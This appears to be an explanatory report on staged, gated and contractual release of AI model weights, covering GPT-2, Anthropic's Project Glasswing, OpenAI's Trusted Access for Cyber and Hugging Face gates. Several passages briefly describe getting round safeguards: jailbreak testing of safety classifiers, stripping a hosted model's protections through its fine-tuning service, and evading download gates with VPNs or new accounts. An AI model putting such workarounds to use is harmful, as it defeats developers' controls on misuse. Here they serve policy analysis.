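# Staged and gated release of AI model components: gated downloads, contracts and escrow

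## What are model components, and what are the ways of restricting them?

A model component, or artifact, is any file that makes up an AI model or accompanies it. The most important component is the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Other components include the code that runs the model, the code and data used to train it, and smaller files. A developer can publish, withhold or restrict access to each component separately. For example, it might require people to log in and fill out a form to download the weights, while withholding the training data. Governments can also require a licence to export certain files.

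Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. But the finished weights are a file that anyone with enough disk space can copy. Whoever gets that file gets the result of that spending and can also alter it, which is why most of the argument about restricting components concerns weights.

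### What each component lets its holder do

Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, sort a model's files into datasets, code and weights. A more detailed guide comes from *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, which goes through the components and describes what access to each one allows. Between them, and with the tokenizer added, they give roughly this list:

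| Component | What it is | What its holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The final numbers from training | Nothing with the weights alone; with the architecture and inference code, run or fine-tune the model at low cost |
| Inference code | The code that loads the weights and produces outputs, often including safety filters | Run the model, given the weights; see how the developer tried to prevent misuse |
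| Tokenizer | The rules that cut text into the units a language model reads | Pass text to the model and read its answers |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Snapshots of the weights from during training | Run or fine-tune a partly trained version |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour | Nothing without the base model; with it, run the changed version |
| Compressed weights | A smaller, less precise copy of the weights | Run the model on cheaper hardware |
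| Training code | The code that defines the architecture and carries out the training | Train a similar model from scratch, given data and computing power |
| Training data | The text, images or other material the model learned from | Study what went into the model; with the training code, retrain it |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as the number of layers | Skip a costly search for good settings |

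A derivative is a model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, compression or conversion. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of new examples. An adapter often comes from a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. It doesn't work without its base model, so a developer who keeps the base model private can distribute adapters without giving recipients much they can use.

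Training code and data are a slower route to a working model than weights. Their holder still has to pay for the training run and needs the engineers' know-how, which is not in any of the files. Seger and colleagues list this "tacit knowledge" as a separate component.

Some of the files that help people check a model also help them copy it. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) distinguishes access to the model itself, components for analysing its risks and components for replicating it, but she points out that these groups overlap. For example, an outside researcher looking for bias in a model and a competitor trying to rebuild it both need the original training data.

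An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whatever its terms and whether or not the developer discloses the training data. Developers often call such models "open source", which usually overstates what they have shared. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) criticizes releases that include little more than an architecture and final weights, and calls for the datasets, the processing and training code, the benchmark tests and the documentation as well. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without the training code and data. Users can still repurpose the model, for which they mainly need the weights. An open-weight model need not be available to everyone. The definition in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) requires the weights to be widely available but allows some restrictions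 on users.

### Receiving the weights, or using them at a distance

Developers can offer hosted access instead of handing over files. The model stays on the servers of the developer or a cloud provider, and users send it requests through a web page, an app, or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the requests. Some APIs also let users fine-tune the model without receiving its weights.

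Basdevant and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which adds things like a user interface, a content filter and usage logs. A developer who hosts a model runs all of these parts for its users, while someone who downloads the weights chooses which to rebuild and may well leave out the filter.

People who can download a model can't always run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running a reduced-precision version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost more than $200,000, not including servers. The full-precision version took eleven. A small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, however, ran on a personal computer. Prices change quickly, and users can rent hardware from a cloud company, but the cost of hardware for the largest models excludes many people whom the licence would allow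 to use them.

### The gradient of release and structured access

Much of the vocabulary comes from two papers. Irene Solaiman, of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, looked at publicised generative systems from 2018 to 2022 and arranged the ways of releasing them along a gradient with six levels:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model or obtain its files. Google's image generator Imagen began this way.
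- Gradual or staged release: the developer opens the model in steps, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.
- Hosted access: people use the model through an interface, as with the image generator Midjourney.
- Cloud-based or API access: outside software can query the model, as with OpenAI's GPT-3.
- Downloadable: people can obtain the weights, but the developer withholds something else, often the training data.
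- Fully open: every component is available for download, as with GPT-J from the research collective EleutherAI.

The more open a system is, the easier it is for outsiders to audit and the harder it is for developers to control the risks. Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a further choice that a developer can make for any system that isn't fully open, including a hosted service, an API or a download.

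The gradient is useful shorthand, but it combines several different things in one scale. Staged release describes timing, and a model can pass through it on the way to another level, as GPT-2 did. The seven-level scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves it out, and the report instead discusses staging as a way to reduce risk. Licences are also hard to place on the gradient. Solaiman cites the language model BLOOM as an example of full openness, although its licence forbids certain uses. The 2026 scale puts BLOOM one step lower because of those restrictions.

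*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) presents a narrower idea. It describes a model as both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use. Structured access means letting people use the tool without giving them enough information to make a modified version. This requires "use controls", which govern who may use the system and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, since a user who can retrain the model can remove any limits built into it. Not all of these controls have to be technical. A developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients could try to remove medical text from the training data, but it could also vet its users and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis.

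Shevlane's case against relying on withheld files rests partly on DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive outputs, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could generate no text unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of the model. Shevlane argues that for a technology with both good and bad uses, no amount of information enables only the good ones.

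One objection to structured access is that it lets developers decide who may do what. Solaiman raises the same worry about gating in general. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing a model lets each user run it but gives them no say in how anyone else does. That seems right, but it depends on somebody building those institutions.

### The mechanisms

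Six mechanisms restrict who gets a model's files or what they may do with them. Developers often combine several.

Staged release makes a model available in steps, by size, component, audience or date. The developer uses the time between steps to look for problems while fewer people have access.

A gated download requires the user to log in, accept conditions and, in some cases, get approval. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, users of a gated model must share at least their username and email address with its author (Hugging Face, *Gated models*). Approval on the site may be automatic or manual.

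Click-through terms are standard terms that a user accepts by clicking, without negotiation. They often include an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. They may also include a flow-down clause, which requires the recipient to impose the same conditions on anyone they pass the model to.

In contractual access, the developer signs a contract with an identified party, and the two can negotiate the terms. The contract can cover either the files themselves or a hosted service.

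An export licence is a government's permission to transfer a controlled item abroad or to a foreign national. The developer cannot waive the requirement, even for a customer it trusts.

Escrow means depositing files with a neutral third party, who releases them only if agreed conditions are met. In a related practice, escrowed review, an outsider inspects the files in a controlled setting and cannot keep a copy.

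### Admission, conduct and revocation

These mechanisms serve three purposes: admission (controlling who gets the files), conduct (controlling what recipients do with them) and revocation (being able to withdraw access later). A restriction that serves one purpose well may not help with another. A gate mainly controls admission, while an acceptable use policy covers conduct. Many licences also provide for revocation, at least on paper.

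A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards and retire the model, according to Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The developer loses all these powers over each downloaded copy, because the copy runs on its owner's machine with no further contact. Users of a hosted model have to send every request to the developer's server, where the developer can check or refuse it.

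How the model is used, and whether revocation works, then depend on the recipient. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover a family of open-weight models, let the company terminate the agreement if a user breaches it. The user must then delete all copies and derivatives. An honest user will presumably comply, but the users Google would most want to stop are the least likely to delete their copies. Removing a model from public sites helps somewhat, because casual users may not look for another copy, but anyone who has already downloaded it keeps it.

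Shevlane describes technical protections for local copies, including weights that work properly only with a secret key, time-limited licence keys, and networks that stop performing when someone alters them. He still calls control over locally run models "an uphill struggle". Limiting access to approved users also becomes harder once the files are downloaded, because an approved user can send them to an unapproved one. Solaiman judges gated downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism" but still of some value as a barrier.

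Hosting is still not fully secure. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its own fine-tuning service. With hosting, though, the provider could detect such an attack and close the account.

### One model, two ways of getting it

A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient notes could download Google's medical model MedGemma and run it locally, or use it as an online service on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform.

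Suppose the hospital downloads the model through a Hugging Face gate. The developer sees an account name, an email address, the time of the request and the answers to any extra questions on the form. It may not learn that a hospital is involved, because Hugging Face grants access to individual users, not organisations. After the download, the developer sees nothing of how the model is used, including the notes, the summaries and the number of departments using it. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* forbid any use that could lead a health regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. If the hospital's software team builds a diagnostic tool on the downloaded model anyway, Google will find out only if somebody tells it. The same terms reserve a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but Google can't remotely control a file of fixed numbers on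 the hospital's own computer. It can block the account from future downloads, demand deletion or go to court. A hospital would have some reason to take such a demand seriously, because it has a name, an address and a legal department.

If the hospital uses a hosted service instead, the provider knows which account is sending requests and how many. It can technically read them too, although a contract may limit what it looks at or keeps. It can also filter requests, slow the account down or shut it off the same day.

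The hospital still has good reasons to prefer the download. It can keep patient data on its own machines, and Google Research's *MedGemma* announcement says the downloaded version is a frozen snapshot, which "unlike an API, will not change unexpectedly". That stability matters a lot to a clinic that has carefully tested one version. But if the developer later discovers that the model drops drug allergies from its summaries, it can correct the hosted version for every customer at once. The downloaded copy will keep making the mistake until someone at the hospital hears about the problem and replaces the file.

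## What does a developer gain by releasing a model in stages?

A developer that releases a model in stages mainly gains time to test it and improve the safeguards before everyone has it. Other people can use that time to prepare. The value of this time depends on what they all get done and how soon somebody else offers an equivalent model.

The main cases of staged release come from 2019 and 2026. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps, each time putting another set of weights on the internet for anyone to copy. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI staged access to hosted models, and no customer received the weights. They could narrow or end that access later, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2.

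### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that writes coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It had trained four versions and worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It published the smallest first, on the reasoning that larger models write more reliably and that experience with one size could inform the decision about the next. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give this timeline, with sizes in parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights):

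| Date (2019) | Model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and the code of a better detector |

Researchers had the sample outputs from the largest model six months before they could download it. They could train detectors on these samples without being able to generate more.

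OpenAI also signed up four research partners. Cornell University studied how readers respond to generated text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from fine-tuned versions. Partners received the model itself under a non-commercial agreement, a secure interface to the larger versions, or both.

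OpenAI published a summary of the agreement. A partner could use the model only for approved internal research and could not pass it to anyone else. It had to report on its work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was tightly capped. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and Solaiman and colleagues suggested that vetting researchers once for access to several models would scale better.

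Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the nonprofit Politiwatch made the most useful measurements for the release decision. In their first study, they hand-picked the most readable outputs. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger models about 75% of the time, close to the rate for real *New York Times* articles.

Hand-picking hides a model's failures, so they ran a second study without it. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10:

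| Model size | Mean credibility |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although the best stories from the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher. This supported releasing the last model, since people could already download one that was nearly as persuasive. But the second study is dated October 2019, two months after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, so the largest jump it measured was for a release OpenAI had already made. It also tested only one news topic.

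The Middlebury team found more cause for concern. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing, and the resulting text mostly matched each ideology. An existing detector, used without further training, caught much less of this text than of ordinary GPT-2 output. OpenAI's own detector identified text from the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model with about 95% accuracy, but anyone with the weights could fine-tune the model and study the published detector.

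Meanwhile, other people were rebuilding GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated it and planned to publish, then changed his mind after talking to researchers. In August 2019, about three months before OpenAI released its largest version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers at Brown University, published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible.

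In November, OpenAI concluded that it had seen useful applications and "minimal evidence of planned misuse". People had discussed misuse on the forums it monitored, but it found no sign that they were writing code to carry it out. OpenAI judged that staging mostly affected people with little or moderate skill, and acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The nine-month staged release produced information that an immediate release would not have, especially about how the model sizes compared. It doesn't show that staging prevented any harm, because GPT-2 was never released all at once for comparison.

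### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic aimed its 2026 release more at giving defenders a head start. On April 7 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model's finds included a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it.

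Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic gave these groups access so that they could find and fix flaws before other developers had similar models. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

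Anthropic published the first results on May 22, about six and a half weeks later, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

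Anthropic separately used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it rated 6,202 suspected flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were in fact high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

That is only 14%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calculated about 6%, based on 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reported findings, which apparently include less severe flaws. Anthropic pointed out that most reports were recent and that its count probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged that maintainers, many of them volunteers, could not keep up, and that some had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch.

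These patch counts leave out the partners' own software, which companies can usually fix faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. This also suggests that defenders could have done much of the work without restricted access to a stronger model.

### One model for two audiences

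On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release, but it made a general release a week later. The safeguards may have passed their final tests that week, but outsiders have little way to tell how much the tests, rather than commercial pressure, determined the date.

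On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic said the classifiers also caught harmless requests. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity restrictions.

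Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief first test. If someone finds one, Anthropic can change the classifiers or close accounts. A US export order that June temporarily cut off all access to both models.

The company has since widened access but kept the split. In August it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. They get a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot prompt the model directly, so they can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) calls this much less risky than direct access. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) and Anthropic's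 *Claude Mythos 5.2* show that two later versions also went only to vetted organisations.

In October Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three. Defense Access covers defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and other individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on a client's systems. Existing Glasswing members moved to the third tier, Specialized Access.

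### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI has a similar arrangement called Trusted Access for Cyber. In May 2026 it had three levels, as Claw Times describes them:

- The ordinary GPT-5.5 had standard safeguards for general use.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access was for verified defenders. Its more precise safeguards allowed work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber was a variant trained to be more permissive. A smaller set of partners could use it for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and for confirming in a controlled environment that a flaw is exploitable.

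The vetting therefore considers the work as well as the applicant. A security team that sorts through bug reports has a weaker claim to the most permissive model than one that tests whether an attack succeeds. This gives the developer finer control than a single list of approved customers, but the developer has to trust applicants' descriptions of their work or monitor what they do.

These programmes also look less and less like stages, because a registration requirement for the most capable models can last indefinitely. Defenders who pass the vetting keep their advantage over those who don't, and the developer can continue selling a model it considers too risky for the public.

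### When a head start helps

The argument for staging is that some protective work is much easier with the model, so the people doing it should get the model before potential attackers do. The argument holds only if they finish the work before an equivalent model becomes available elsewhere, which could happen if a rival releases one, someone replicates the original or its weights leak.

In an example with invented numbers, defenders with early access find 600 serious flaws and fix 100 a week, so they need six weeks to fix them all. The developer restricts its model until they finish, but at some point a rival publishes an equally capable one without safeguards. Exposure is measured in flaw-weeks. One flaw-week is one flaw left open for a week while attackers have such a model.

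| Scenario | Flaws open when attackers get such a model | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model on the first day | 600 | 1,800 flaw-weeks |
| The rival model arrives after five weeks | 100 | 50 flaw-weeks |
| The rival model arrives after ten weeks | 0 | 0 flaw-weeks |

If the rival takes ten weeks, the defenders finish four weeks early. Restricting the model after week six doesn't help them fix these flaws any further, but it keeps everyone else waiting for access. If the rival takes five weeks, the defenders miss the deadline but still avoid about 97% of the exposure.

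So the condition is too strict for work that people can do piece by piece. It holds better when partial work is worth little. For instance, an attacker may need only one of the last 100 flaws to get into a hospital's network.

In the illustration, a flaw also counts as closed once a patch exists, but users still have to install the patch. Anthropic describes a convention of publishing details about 45 days after a patch is available, to give users time to update. Six weeks of patching plus 45 days is more than 12 weeks, so even the ten-week rival would arrive before that period ends.

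Defenders may have had a head start of about 20 weeks in 2026. On June 2 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in the class of Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. On August 14, about 18 weeks after Project Glasswing began, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities and trailed only those two on a test of exploiting them. The 20-week estimate includes the two weeks for which Z.ai held back the weights. It also assumes that GLM-5.3 is equivalent to Mythos, which it might not be, since the reported comparisons didn't include Mythos.

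That was long enough for the software industry's usual 90-day disclosure period to pass for flaws that defenders reported in April and May. It left much less time for flaws that were still unreported, including another 827 serious ones that Anthropic had confirmed but not yet reported to anyone as of May 22.

### Replication, publicity and privilege

GPT-2 is the standard example for people who think staging is futile, because researchers outside OpenAI rebuilt the model while the company was still withholding it. OpenAI partly agreed, writing that "security through obscurity" would not work against motivated actors once it had described the method and released smaller versions. Staging by size will always have this weakness, because each release helps people build the next larger one.

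Replicating a model takes skill, money and time, so even a temporary restriction delays many would-be users. Replicators may also agree to wait, as Leahy did. But a developer planning a staged release needs some idea of what others are about to publish, and OpenAI mostly could not find out how far replication efforts had got.

Leaks can end the waiting period even sooner. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days. Each partner that receives the weights adds to this risk, and Meta's language model LLaMA leaked this way in 2023. Hosted access avoids the added risk because partners never receive the weights.

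Critics also see staging as advertising. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also publicly criticised the restricted rollout. About a month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted teams, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026), an article credited to an AI model.

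Anthropic can point to partners such as Mozilla, and to the AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep cyberattacks. Anthropic also has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. That reason no longer applies once a patch is out, but the public record has been incomplete. Garrity (2026), who tracks the project for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic published a ledger of its disclosures on May 22 and then did not update it until the project was nearly five months old. A company can want publicity and still have a dangerous model, so a regularly updated ledger would be better evidence than arguments about the company's motives.

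Publicity can also increase the risk, because a developer who announces that a model is too dangerous to release tells potential attackers what to look for. OpenAI saw people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 soon after the announcement and attributed this to the media coverage. It noted that the discussions had declined by May.

The third complaint is about who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in the security industry, with AI companies helping to decide who has it. For example, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products, had Mythos Preview from the first day, while competitors outside the programme did not have it.

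A developer can reasonably start with the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. But when it had admitted about 200 organisations, it also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and the delay harms those left out.

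*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, select early users. This would also protect outside auditors, who may otherwise fear losing access if they publish unflattering findings. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the larger cybersecurity work. A board seems a good way to address favouritism, but it would need to act quickly, because time spent choosing recipients shortens the head start.

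### Staging a release that cannot be undone

For open-weight models, the most detailed advice comes from Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai. Because a developer can't withdraw open weights, its authors want stricter risk thresholds for them than for hosted models, and they sort models into three zones:

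- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that somebody has modified to remove the safeguards. The developer can release the weights in full.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or hosting the model while it decides about the weights.
- Red: the risk is unacceptable, and the developer should suspend or postpone the release.

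To place a model in a zone, the developer should test the worst version that others could make from it. That includes fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks, because current safety training often fails after a few steps of further training. The developer should also compare the model with what people can already get elsewhere. If equivalent capabilities are cheap and available, releasing the weights adds little risk.

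The framework gives developers a further reason to wait. The acceptable level of risk depends partly on how well society can withstand the harm when the model is released, so the same weights could be too risky in April and tolerable in September if defenders have patched enough software in between. The developer has to check that the patching has happened, not assume it has because time has passed. Özcan and colleagues similarly argue that developers should open models on evidence that the risks are manageable, not because of precedent or commercial pressure.

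Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, an assessment that benefits Z.ai, which both developed the model and co-wrote the paper. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai broadened hosted access, and finally it released the weights. This order is sensible because every step before the last is reversible. It also allowed the final product to be fully open. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after the two-week hold, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which places almost no limits on use.

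Two weeks is short for this purpose. Maintainers took about that long to patch a single serious flaw from Mythos Preview, and the usual disclosure period is 90 days. The hold may have given Z.ai enough time to finish its own safety tests, but it gave defenders outside the programme little time to prepare.

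## How does a gated download work, and what does it check?

Developers who release weights in stages on Hugging Face usually use a gate to let some people download them before others. Hugging Face lists early access to research models as a common use for gates, but many gates are permanent and give access to anyone who accepts the terms.

A gate applies to a repository, which holds a model's files and a page describing it. According to Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, developers can gate datasets the same way, so they can gate the training data and leave the weights open, or do the opposite.

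### From the request to the files

Models on the site have no gate by default, but the author can turn one on from the model's settings page. Visitors to a gated model's page can still read the description and often see which files exist. On the page for Meta's *Llama-3.1-405B*, for example, they can see the size of each file but can't open any of them.

Applicants log in, then click one button to accept the author's conditions and share their username and email address. They can only do this in a browser, so a person has to apply before a script can download anything.

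The author can add text boxes, tick boxes, date fields, menus and a list of countries to the form. A sample form in Hugging Face's documentation has fields for the applicant's company, country and purpose (research, education or other), and a tick box for agreeing to non-commercial use only. The author can read the answers, but the documentation doesn't describe any check on whether they are true.

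Hugging Face can check a user's location itself from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Gated model authors can block users in the European Union, for instance because the licence forbids distribution there. Organisations on the Enterprise Plus plan can also block other countries or regions. These blocks don't stop someone with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

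Approval is automatic by default, so users get access as soon as they share their details. With manual approval, the request waits for the author's decision. A person may never read it, because the author can write a program that approves requests through Hugging Face's API, for example after the applicant pays on another website.

As Hugging Face describes it, a request can have one of four statuses:

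| Status | Can the user download? | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | No | The author accepts or rejects the request |
| Accepted | Yes | The author can withdraw access at any time |
| Rejected | No | The user cannot apply again |
| Reset | No | The user gets an email and can accept the terms and apply again |

Resetting is useful when an author changes the terms and wants existing users to agree to the new version.

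To download the files with a script, an approved user creates an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. The script sends the token, and the site lets it download whatever that user can. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced in June that automated jobs on services such as GitHub could read a user's gated models without a stored token. So a person has to be approved only once, and their programs can then download the model any number of times.

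### Individuals and organisations

Hugging Face approves individual users, not organisations, so five engineers at one company who want the same gated model must each apply separately. To revoke the company's access later, the model's author has to find and reject each of them, perhaps with only their email addresses as a clue to where they work.

The Llama 3.1 licence defines "you" to include an employer, if the person who accepts has the authority to bind it. So if clicking to accept creates a binding contract, Hugging Face may have approved one engineer while the licence covers the whole company.

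Authors with a paid team or enterprise plan can save applicants some work by grouping models and datasets into a collection and making one decision for the whole collection. Each approval still grants access to one person.

A gate normally applies only to people outside the organisation that hosts the model. In 2026, Hugging Face added an option to make the organisation's own members apply too. Only the organisation's administrators, the repository's creator and the administrators of the repository's resource group, if it has one, can skip the request. Other members have to apply, even if their role lets them edit the organisation's files. A university lab could use this for a model trained on patient records, so that students who joined for an unrelated project don't get the files automatically. The option doesn't let an outside organisation apply as a group.

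### Withdrawing access

An author can block a user at any time without notice, even if the approval was automatic. A blocked user can no longer download the files, or any later version, from that repository.

Blocking a user doesn't disable copies they already have. For example, the cloud company Exoscale needs a customer's Hugging Face token to import a gated model, but then runs the model from its own stored copy, so the model keeps running even if the author later blocks the customer. The author then has to rely on the licence. The Llama 3.1 and Gemma licences both require users to delete the model when the licence is terminated.

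A rejection also applies only to the account, so the same person could apply again with a new account and another email address. A careful reviewer might notice, but automatic approval would give them access.

### Apertus 1.5: a gate on an open licence

Apertus is a family of language models built mainly by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The developers released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to Hack Apertus, a series of programming events built around the models. They publish the weights, training data and code. The weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use.

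They still put a gate on the download. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gate records users' agreement to an acceptable use policy and gives the developers a way to send them updates. Users who click "Agree" on the page for the smaller model, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, confirm that they have read and accepted the licence and the policy, and share their email address and username.

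The gate checks only that someone logged in to a particular account clicked the button. The developers have only the user's word that they read either document. They don't ask for the user's real name, employer or plans, so the user has no need to lie about them.

The email addresses let the developers tell users about new weights. When people ask them to remove personal data, the developers update their data filters and aim to release new weights at least twice a year. They strongly advise users to download the new version every six months. Blocking a user is therefore a less attractive punishment, because that person would keep the old weights and lose the easiest route to a version with the requested data removed.

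A gate covers everything in the repository, even documents meant to be public. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5*, an evaluation of how the developers document their training data, notes that the public summary of that data is behind the gate. Anyone can read another copy on GitHub without giving an email address.

People who republish the model decide for themselves whether to gate it. The maker of a text-only conversion, *Apertus 1.5 8B*, added a similar gate with instant approval, though the Apache licence doesn't require one. An uploader of the previous version removed its gate, which they called "privacy-violating", and named the result *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated*.

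### Llama: reviewed requests

Meta's *Request Access to Llama Models*, the form on its own website, requires much more: a legal first and last name, date of birth, email address, country, organisation and job title. Applicants must give the organisation's full name "with all corporate identifiers" and avoid acronyms, and Meta warns that those who don't may be unable to get any models.

Meta's Hugging Face form is similar. In one test repository, Meta also included a field that records the user's location from their IP address, and warned that users could not edit the form after submitting it.

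Meta has more reason than the Apertus developers to want these details. Its licence for Llama 3.1 excludes companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, unless Meta grants them a separate licence. Accurate organisation names would help Meta spot applicants from those companies. Names and birth dates could also help it screen applicants against sanctions lists, though the form doesn't give this as a reason.

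Applicants state their own name, birth date, employer and job title and promise to follow the use policy. The form doesn't require an identity document or proof of employment. The location comes from the connection, so an applicant can't simply type in a different country, although a VPN would change the result.

In 2023, Meta required people who wanted Llama 2 to apply first on Meta's website and then on Hugging Face, using the same email address for both, according to Meta's *Access Llama 2 on Hugging Face*. The shared address linked the Hugging Face account to an application Meta had already approved, but it didn't establish who the applicant was.

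A reviewer can reject an application with an obviously fake name and company, but someone who uses a real engineer's name and employer is much harder to catch. Reviews can also be inconsistent. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user described getting the model through Meta's website after being refused on Hugging Face. Another user replied that Meta's staff, not Hugging Face's, make these decisions. If the same person can pass one review and fail the other, a refusal isn't good evidence that Meta found a problem.

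### Medical models: proof of training

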